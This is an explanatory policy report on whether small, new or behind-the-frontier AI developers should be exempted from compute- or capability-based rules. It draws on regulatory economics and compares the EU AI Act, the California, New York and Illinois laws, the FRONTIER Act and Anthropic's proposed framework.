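# Exemptions for new and smaller developers under binding AI compute or capability thresholds

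## What thresholds, caps and exemptions are

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply only above a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. In AI, the quantity has mostly been the amount of computing used to make a model. Some laws also include an exemption, or carve-out, that frees smaller developers from some of the requirements. Some proposals for stricter rules would do this for both smaller and newer developers.

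How much an exemption matters depends on the rule it modifies. Excusing a start-up from filing a report is a much smaller concession than excusing it from a ban, even when the two clauses have the same wording.

### Training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A similar-looking unit, FLOP/s, measures how many operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

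In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, would occupy about ten thousand A100s for a year. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as high.

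Lawmakers chose training compute mostly for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it before training starts because they know the model's design and the amount of data, so duties such as securing the run against theft can begin before the model exists. Outsiders can in principle check the figure afterwards, since a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming a reported figure, or of showing that a developer disclosed every relevant run. Regulators therefore rely heavily on what developers tell them.

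For exemptions, the most important feature of a compute threshold is the cost of reaching it. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or young companies can spend that much, so a compute threshold already exempts small developers without mentioning them, and it is cheap to administer. This protection weakens over time. The same paper cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with smaller budgets. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 legal briefing, cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

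Heim and Koessler do not think compute measures danger well. More compute tends to mean lower loss (the model's error in prediction), lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise and the imprecision accumulates. They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter that shows regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and makes the companies that build them invest in understanding the risk. Crude measures should trigger light duties that a regulator can withdraw, such as notification and testing, while burdensome and final requirements should wait for a better measure.

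Parts of that 2024 account are now dated. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to the growing weight of reinforcement learning, another kind of training, and of test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it answers. Yet *Beyond Training*, a survey published in September 2026, found no regime that attaches an obligation to test-time compute. Better algorithms also weaken the threshold. The law-journal article cites research estimating that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a result that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24, below even the European threshold.

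### Capability thresholds

An alternative is to set the threshold by what a model can do. A capability threshold might be the point at which tests show that a model gives an amateur real help towards a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have company frameworks in which crossing a capability threshold leads to stronger security and tighter controls on release.

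A capability threshold is much more closely related to the harm. It is also slow and expensive to apply, since a model must exist before anyone can test it. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might also tune a model's score on a particular benchmark to stay under the threshold while losing little real capability. A compute threshold is harder to game because, with the same techniques, less training compute produces a worse model.

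Most people who defend compute thresholds want to apply them first and capability thresholds second. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 opinion piece in Transformer, describes a system in which compute decides which models developers must test, and the test results decide which models face restrictions. It argues that relying on capability alone would require a long and costly evaluation of every new model, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. California's law has a somewhat similar structure. Compute and revenue determine which developers must publish a safety framework, and that framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

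A compute filter can miss dangerous systems that fall below its threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that a system trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. A small model of that sort would never reach the second stage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so a threshold applied to each model separately can miss what the combined system can do. The Transformer piece accepts that testing everything would catch some dangerous models that a compute filter misses, but judges the cost too high. That judgment seems right for a rule about who must run tests, but it is harder to accept for a rule meant to stop something from being built at all.

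### Triggers and caps

A trigger is a threshold that imposes duties on developers who cross it. A cap is a limit that developers may not exceed. The same number can serve as either. Under the Illinois law, developers may train a model with more than 10^26 operations but must complete paperwork, and the largest developers must also have an annual outside audit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines treaty proposals in which a compute threshold marks the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use a compute threshold as the line for a pause in development.

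An exemption from a trigger leaves the regulator with less information and less assurance about the exempt developers, while an exemption from a cap lets them do what the cap forbids everyone else to do. Heim and Koessler hold that crude measures should go with mild requirements, and they consider training compute a very crude measure. A cap on training compute conflicts with that principle, because a cap is about the most severe requirement available.

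A cap can limit each developer separately or all developers together. If each of ten developers may use 10^26 FLOP a year, together they may use 10^27, and an eleventh developer raises that total by a tenth without breaking any rule. A cap on the total would keep it at 10^27 however many developers there were, but it would tend to shut out newcomers, because the eleventh could start only if others gave up some of their compute. Chip production caps, which appear in two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, limit a total.

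As of early December 2026, the main AI laws use thresholds to trigger duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers above its threshold to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the four laws limits how much compute a developer may use in training. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports but did not limit training compute either.

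Two proposals would allow caps, but neither is law. In November 2026 California's government recommended that the state gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would limit the computing power a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal AI body limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier progress, in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

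### Five forms of exemption

Exemptions vary in how much they let go and for how long. Most take one of five forms, or mix them.

- Full exclusion removes a class of developers from the rule. A cap on training runs might simply not apply to companies with revenue under $500 million.
- With lighter duties, the developer stays inside the rule and has less to do. In California every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report on a new model, but only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.
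- A reserve is a slice of a total cap that the regulator keeps back for newcomers, say 5% of a national budget of training compute.
- A delay postpones full coverage. California tests revenue over the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the heavier duties in 2028.
- Case-by-case relief leaves the decision to the regulator. Heim and Koessler would allow this for precautions that rest on compute alone: if testing showed a precaution to be unnecessary, the developer could drop it.

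Unlike the other forms on the list, a reserve is a share of a total, so it requires a law that sets one. None of the four laws above does, so an AI reserve is hypothetical for now. A reserve is also the only form that by design keeps newcomers' activity within the limit. Under a cap, each of the other forms can add activity beyond the limit unless the drafter sets a separate limit for exempt developers.

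### Small, new and behind the frontier

Small developers, new entrants and developers behind the frontier are often different companies, but people who argue for exemptions tend to speak of them as if they were the same.

Whether a developer counts as small depends on which resource is measured. California measures revenue and includes that of affiliates, so a subsidiary of a high-revenue company does not count as small just because its own revenue is low. But a laboratory with no parent and no sales may still have a lot of investors' money. Heim and Koessler estimate that $70 million of chip time was enough to reach 10^26 operations. That is a seventh of the revenue at which California calls a developer large, so a company could train what the law defines as a frontier model and still count as small.

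A developer is new if it was not active, or was below a stated size, when the limit took effect. A carmaker or sovereign wealth fund that opened its first AI laboratory next year would be new despite being large. A university group that has trained modest models for a decade is small but not new.

"Behind the frontier" is the hardest of these to define because the frontier itself has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that some writers define it by comparison with the best current models, and others by training compute or by a mixture of capability and risk. Under a relative definition, the boundary moves as the best models improve, so a developer can fall behind it if its own models stay the same. A fixed compute threshold doesn't move, so a model can pass it and still be well behind the best. If more than 200 models do pass 10^26 operations by 2030, most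 of them will be in that position.

A small developer may still be close to the frontier. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, usually while using a small fraction of the original compute. A young firm that started from another developer's openly released model could get much of that benefit without a large training run of its own.

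The first question for a cap is whether developers who qualify under one of these labels could together do enough to defeat it. That depends partly on who qualifies, whether their activity counts towards the limit, when the exemption ends, and who monitors them in the meantime. AI offers almost no evidence on this because the caps do not exist yet, but older regimes do. Governments have had to fit small or late-arriving actors into limits on fishing, carbon emissions, airport slots, warships and ozone-depleting chemicals, and bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how closely to monitor small actors.

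## Why small or new developers are exempted, and when it is worth it

The case for exempting small firms from a regulation has four parts. Complying has fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a firm produces. Those costs weigh more on a small firm because it has less output to spread them over. New firms keep a market competitive, so a rule that deters them leaves consumers somewhat worse off. And regulators have limited staff, who should spend their time where most of the harm is. All four are plausible for AI, though most of the evidence comes from other industries, and the point about staff can also be used to argue against exemptions.

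### Fixed costs

Before a US company sells securities to the public, it usually has to file a long disclosure document. In *Does Size Matter*, a 2004 law article on small-business exemptions, Bradford points out that the lawyers and accountants do much the same work whether the company is raising $1 million or $100 million. Finding out whether a new rule applies and designing the forms also cost about the same for any firm. A large firm can hire a specialist to handle the reports, while the owner of a small firm often handles them personally.

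Bradford cites an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee complying with federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. He is wary of such figures because many come from asking firms what they spend, and firms have a political reason to exaggerate. But many of the rules already partly exempted small firms, which would hide some of the difference.

A later study counted firms instead of asking them about costs. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards used a database that counts the restrictions in US federal rules by industry over nearly five decades. When an industry's restrictions rose by 10%, its number of small firms fell by about 0.5%, while Chambers and McLaughlin report no significant change in the number of large ones. This is only a correlation, and a modest one, but it is in the direction the fixed-cost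 argument predicts.

The evidence on AI is mostly testimony. In *What Counts as an AI Startup*, a recorded conversation from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investor Guido Appenzeller describes AI start-ups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. He argues that writing an impact report would slow such a team substantially. The firm invests in these companies, so it is hardly neutral, but the description is believable.

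Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, call the compliance costs of proposed AI rules steep but do not estimate them. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million. Compliance costs of $1 million would add about 1.4% to that, and costs of $10 million about 14%. A developer that can afford the run would find the first a nuisance, but the second might change its plans.

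The fixed-cost argument is also much weaker for a cap than for a reporting duty. Under a cap, a developer mainly loses the value of the models it is not allowed to train, and that loss grows with the developer's ambitions. A small developer that never meant to train above the cap loses very little, apart from the expense of proving how much compute it used.

### Competition and the regulator's time

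Appenzeller uses history to argue for protecting entry. He says that Google, Tesla, Meta and Amazon, unlike Microsoft, were still start-ups 20 years ago or did not exist. "Start-up" is a loose description of Google and Amazon, which were both public companies by 2005, but several of today's largest companies were once small challengers.

It is less clear that safety rules keep challengers out of AI. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. In August 2026 he called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. If he is right, an exemption from safety rules would leave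 the main barriers in place, because a start-up that can't get chips gains little from avoiding an audit.

Entry is also the only one of the four premises that could justify exempting a developer that is new but rich, such as a sovereign wealth fund's first AI laboratory. Such a laboratory can afford lawyers, and it probably needs less help to enter the market than anyone else.

One argument for exempting small firms is that a regulator with 20 inspectors can't visit a thousand firms. Basu and Dixit (2017), in *Too Small to Regulate*, argue that this is instead a reason to prefer industries with a few large companies. Under limited liability, a company can't lose more than it owns, so a fine big enough to deter a small firm may be more than it can pay. Sending enough inspectors to many small firms is also expensive, whereas managers in a large corporation do some of the monitoring themselves.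 Basu and Dixit have product quality and environmental or health standards in mind, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Exempting small firms does save inspectors' time, but it leaves any harm those firms do unaddressed.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Large AI companies have asked for regulation, and some of their rivals suspect their motives. An established company can gain from a rule with high fixed costs, despite having to pay them, because the rule hurts its smaller competitors more. Appenzeller and Perault predict that high compliance costs will concentrate the market and leave consumers with fewer choices.

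This criticism intensified in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for intentionally slowing AI development and for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Ferguson responded on 15 September that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He did not name Anthropic and said this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules.

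Two weeks later President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of oversight: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, but it includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

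The newsletter AI Central bases its criticism on that line. It argues that the developers that signed the accord already have such arrangements, so they would comply from the first day if Congress made it law, while mid-sized competitors and developers of openly released models would have to pay for everything from scratch. Another newsletter, amuse on X, puts more emphasis on a shortage of qualified auditors. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an auditor on retainer and wait its turn, but a laboratory of 12 engineers can't. Neither newsletter estimates what compliance would cost.

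One reply is that legislators can aim the expensive duties at large developers, and some are trying to. As amuse on X acknowledges, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation only from developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. The 12 engineers are far below those thresholds. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also says that federal rules should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that nothing in the accord legally compels the signers to change their behaviour. The accord is therefore not much of a barrier to entry, at least until Congress codifies it.

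These replies don't show that the companies' motives are pure, but those motives may not matter much. A rule that prevents more harm than it costs is worth having even if the companies that asked for it profit. The charge is more useful as a reason for legislators to keep fixed costs low and to make sure there are enough auditors before audits become compulsory.

The accusation that established developers are acting in bad faith is harder to assess under a cap on training. If the cap exempted newcomers, they could catch up with the established developers, who would therefore want them covered. A cartel would want that, but so would anyone who seriously meant the limit to hold, which makes the demand weak evidence of bad faith.

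### Weighing cost against harm

The standard economic test sets motives aside. Exempt an actor if applying the rule to it would cost more than the harm this would prevent. Bradford expresses the test as a formula. Let *F* be the fixed cost of regulating a firm, *a* the variable cost per unit of the firm's size, and *b* the benefit per unit of size. Regulating a firm of size *S* then costs *F* + *aS* and produces a benefit of *bS*, so exemption is worthwhile when

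*S* < *F* / (*b* − *a*).

If the fixed cost is $100,000, the variable cost is $1 a unit and the benefit is $3 a unit, firms that produce fewer than 50,000 units should be exempt.

Catastrophic AI accidents can't be measured in units, so the benefit of a rule has to be estimated from how much it lowers the probability of one. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's model has a 0.001 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 billion, and that a rule would cut this chance by a fifth. The rule prevents 0.001 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 million, of expected harm a year. The rule should cover the developer if compliance costs $500,000 a year, but an exemption makes sense if it costs $3 million. The calculation doesn't depend on revenue, so the benefit is the same $2 million for a laboratory with $1 million in sales as for one with $10 billion, if their models are equally risky.

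Nobody knows the real inputs, and the answer depends heavily on them. At an accident probability of one in 100,000, the prevented harm is only $20,000 a year, and almost any paperwork costs more than that. With the original probability and a loss of $1 trillion, the prevented harm is $200 million a year. The rule's effectiveness matters just as much. If developers produce documents but their models are no safer, the rule fails the test for large developers too, and the remedy is to improve the rule rather than exempt small developers.

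Some small developers could not afford to comply even where the test favours regulating them. For Bradford, the cost that counts is that of the firm's cheapest response to the rule, which may be to merge or close. In his example, five small firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that brings benefits of 90 at each firm. An exemption would be justified if complying separately were their cheapest option, but not if they could merge for 50 and then comply for 350, because the total cost would be 400 against a benefit of 450. Bradford counts any loss of competition as part of the cost of merging, so a16z's concern becomes another cost to estimate.

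### What firms do in Kaplow's model

The test so far treats each firm's output as fixed. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017), a mathematical study by a Harvard law professor, allows firms to change their output in response to the rule. Firms in the model differ in efficiency, and the regulator can see how much each one produces but not how efficient it is. Each unit of output does harm *h*_N if the firm is exempt and a smaller harm *h*_R if it complies. Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit. A firm has to comply if its output exceeds a threshold, *q*_E.

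With a threshold *q*_E in the middle of the range, the most efficient firms produce well above it and accept the rule. The least efficient produce less than *q*_E, as they would with no regulation. Firms of middling efficiency produce exactly *q*_E. Some of these have cut their output to escape the rule, while others would produce less, or not be in business, if the rule covered everyone.

Kaplow shows that it can be useful for a firm to cut output to qualify for an exemption, though people usually count this against exemptions. A firm that complies and produces *q*_R does total harm *h*_R × *q*_R. If it shrinks to the threshold, it does *h*_N × *q*_E instead. Suppose it would make 100 units under the rule, at a harm of $1 each, but makes 60 units when exempt, at a harm of $1.50 each. Total harm falls from $100 to $90. If each exempt unit did $3 of harm, the total would instead rise to $180.

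Kaplow's more surprising result is that the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is. A firm that is undecided between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption would save as much on compliance as it would lose in profit from lower output, so its choice affects society only through the change in harm. The exemption also keeps open less efficient firms that would have closed under the full rule. If their output does enough harm, society is better off without them, and a higher cost of compliance doesn't change this. The expense of compliance alone is therefore not an argument for a generous exemption, although small firms make this argument most often.

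Kaplow's model sets competition policy aside, so it doesn't count the benefits of new firms entering the market, which matter for AI. It also assumes that harm rises with each unit of output, so a firm can reduce harm by shrinking. An AI developer that cuts back a training run to stay under a compute threshold probably does end up with a less dangerous model, but holding down revenue while training the same model doesn't make that model any safer.

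### Bradford against Pierce

In *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998), the law professor Richard Pierce argued against special treatment for small firms. Bradford, who disagrees with him, reports Pierce's view that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Pierce also holds that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs and should not exist otherwise.

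Kaplow gives some support to the claim about harm. He mentions China's decision to shut down small businesses that caused a vastly disproportionate amount of water pollution, although lighter regulation of small firms was probably part of why they polluted so much. He adds that small firms tend to be "judgment proof", meaning they own too little to pay the damages a court might award. The threat of a lawsuit therefore restrains them less, which is normally a reason for regulating in advance.

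Bradford replies that a rule can be worthwhile overall and still do more harm than good at the smallest firms. Even if Pierce is right that regulation achieves most per unit of size at small firms, a firm of zero size does no harm, so regulating it brings no benefit but still incurs the fixed cost. As size increases, the benefit eventually catches up with the cost, and firms below that size should be exempt. Bradford reaches the same conclusion from the opposite assumption that big business causes most of the harm, a view he associates with Ralph Nader.

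He doesn't think every exemption is worth having, though. Officials have to draft and police it, firms have to work out whether they qualify, and some will restructure so that they do. In a companion article, Bradford (2004) concludes that an exemption is efficient only if the cost of regulating the group exceeds the benefit of regulating it and these costs of the exemption combined. When the exemption's costs are high, it may be better to have no exemption, so his position is closer to Pierce's than their initial disagreement suggests.

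### When one model can do the harm

Bradford's argument depends on the benefit of regulation falling to zero as the firm gets smaller. This is roughly true for many AI harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a small fraction of conversations, a developer with 1% of the users causes roughly 1% of the injuries, so exempting it does little harm.

The assumption fails for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one user may be enough, even if the developer has five employees and no sales. Compliance would then prevent some harm even at zero revenue. In the example above, that harm would start at $2 million a year, so if compliance costs less than that, an exemption is not worthwhile at any revenue.

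Some of the best evidence that small developers can build powerful models comes from people who want to exempt them. In the a16z conversation, Appenzeller says that a couple of PhD students sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. He objects that compute thresholds would cover these students, but his example is at least as strong an objection to revenue thresholds, which would exempt them. Appenzeller and Perault also discuss a DeepSeek model built on top of Meta's Llama. They think its final training run probably cost under $1,000, while all the research and development behind it cost closer to $1 billion. If a small developer did the same, its own spending and sales would not show how capable the model was.

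Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can bear the cost of a rule, but a regulator can learn little from it about how much harm the rule would prevent, which is the other half of the test. Bradford advises measuring size by whatever increases the benefits of regulation, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the amount discharged for a pollution rule. For catastrophic AI risk, that measure is capability, and revenue is an even worse guide to capability than training compute is.

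A size exemption is especially unsuited to a capability threshold, because a developer crosses that threshold when tests find a dangerous capability in its model. Many models above a compute threshold are harmless, so an exemption from a compute-based rule will often go to a small developer that posed no danger.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose 20 developers each have one model above a compute threshold, and the average chance of an accident is 0.001 a year per model. If all of the risk comes from a single model, its chance of an accident is 0.02 a year. Applying the rule to its developer then prevents $40 million of expected harm a year, and applying it to the other 19 prevents none. Before anyone has tested the models, the best estimate is $2 million for each, and an exemption might be reasonable if compliance is expensive. Once tests have identified the risky model, exempting its developer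 for being small would give up $40 million of expected protection a year.

If small developers were also exempt from the tests, nobody would find the dangerous model. If the tests are too expensive for them, the government could pay for the tests or run them itself, and small developers would still be subject to the rule. In this example, testing all 20 models would be worth it if the tests and compliance by the one developer that failed them cost less than $40 million a year in total.

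## Who is exempt under AI laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and two US federal proposals (the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic) all use training compute to determine which developers are exempt. They differ mainly in what other criteria they add. The EU adds very little, the states add revenue, and the federal proposals add spending on AI.

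### The European Union

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

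Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, but only with arguments about the model, so a start-up can't rebut it by citing its small staff. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model a systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the EU approach with US bills, which often combine a higher compute threshold with a cost or revenue test.

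Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, don't have to provide the documentation or the information for companies that build on it. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so open models above 10^25 FLOP don't qualify. That seems right, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are on thousands of computers.

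Small and medium-sized companies get even less relief. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, call for simplified ways for them to comply. That means less paperwork, but they still have to test their models and reduce the risks.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written to spare "smaller companies and less capable systems", in the words of the Carnegie Endowment. A developer whose models all stay at or below 10^26 operations has no obligations under the law. One that exceeds this threshold and has revenue of $500 million or less is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a report on each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. According to Lawfare, such a company must publish basic information even before it has any revenue.

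A smaller developer doesn't have to write a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It is also exempt from the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which applies only to large frontier developers. If it skipped its model report, it would be breaking the law but wouldn't risk that fine.

The $500 million revenue threshold appears to reflect bargaining more than any estimate of risk. The bill originally defined large developers by compute alone. A California Assembly committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill's authors raised it to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. The state's technology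 department now makes recommendations each year, but only the legislature can change the thresholds.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will affect how the state manages AI risk for years. A revenue threshold chosen as a compromise in 2025 could last a long time.

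Some critics object to the revenue test. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article, points out that the law counts a company's entire revenue, not just what it earns from AI. A retailer with $600 million in sales that trained one model above 10^26 operations would count as a large developer, while a specialist AI company with $400 million in sales and a much better model would not. The article adds that economists generally dislike such thresholds because they impose different costs on companies doing the same thing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a related worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the thresholds.

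As first passed, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, and it excluded accredited universities doing academic research. Amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. As in California, smaller frontier developers must publish model reports and report incidents, but New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new state office. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

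Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but requires large developers to get an annual outside audit. California's bill once required audits from 2030, but the requirement was dropped to reduce opposition. Smaller developers therefore gain more from the exemption in Illinois, where a company that passes $500 million in revenue has to pay for an auditor as well as write a framework.

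### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers, each adding to the duties of the tier below.

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
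- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and regularly report the risks from models it uses internally.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

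The filed text misprints the compute threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, or 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended 10^26 operations, and its revenue and spending figures match the bill's.

The revenue figures are three-year totals, so $50 million is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's threshold. For most developers, the $1 billion in spending is the harder condition to meet. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends tying coverage to large investments in research and development, saying it keeps the bill from covering start-ups.

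The bill's sponsors seem to have changed their minds about revenue over the summer. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. That draft covered developers with more than about 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another post in the series.

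The change helps some companies and hurts others. The discussion draft would have covered a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company stays in the bottom tier because its three-year spending is only $600 million. It would still be a large developer under California law, but the Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the Act displaced them, the company would no longer have to publish a safety framework anywhere in the United States.

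Developers in the bottom tier could also comply by publishing very little. A model report must include any assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its safety framework, but these developers don't need a framework. A developer without one could report the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, with no risk assessment. It must publish a report only when it deploys the model, which the bill defines as making the model available to a third party, so a company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't have to publish one.

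The bill's emergency powers have no such exemption. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed. These powers are the part of the bill closest to a cap, and they apply to even the smallest frontier developers, though the secretary would know much less about those developers' models.

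The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Yet officials would have to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the thresholds, and such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a dangerous model needed only 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028, Congress would have to pass another law to cover its developer.

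LegiScan's bill-tracking page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The page listed no further action as of 9 September.

### Anthropic's framework and the dispute over 10^25

Anthropic (2026) proposed its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense because dangerous models may take less compute to train.

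Developers that meet these conditions would have to publish a safety framework and regular risk reports, test their models, hire independent evaluators and maintain a security programme. Other developers would have no obligations, because the framework has no lower tier like California's. For example, a developer with a model trained using 10^26 operations, $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in annual research spending would not have to report incidents.

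Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft federal bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

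The day after the leak, David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser in 2024, attacked the compute threshold. He asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and said the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

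Sacks is right that 10^25 is a low threshold. Many start-ups can afford the chip time, which costs about $7 million, and if prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, it will cost less than $1 million by 2030. But if the bill keeps the framework's financial conditions, it will cover only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A start-up that spends $7 million on a training run is far below either figure.

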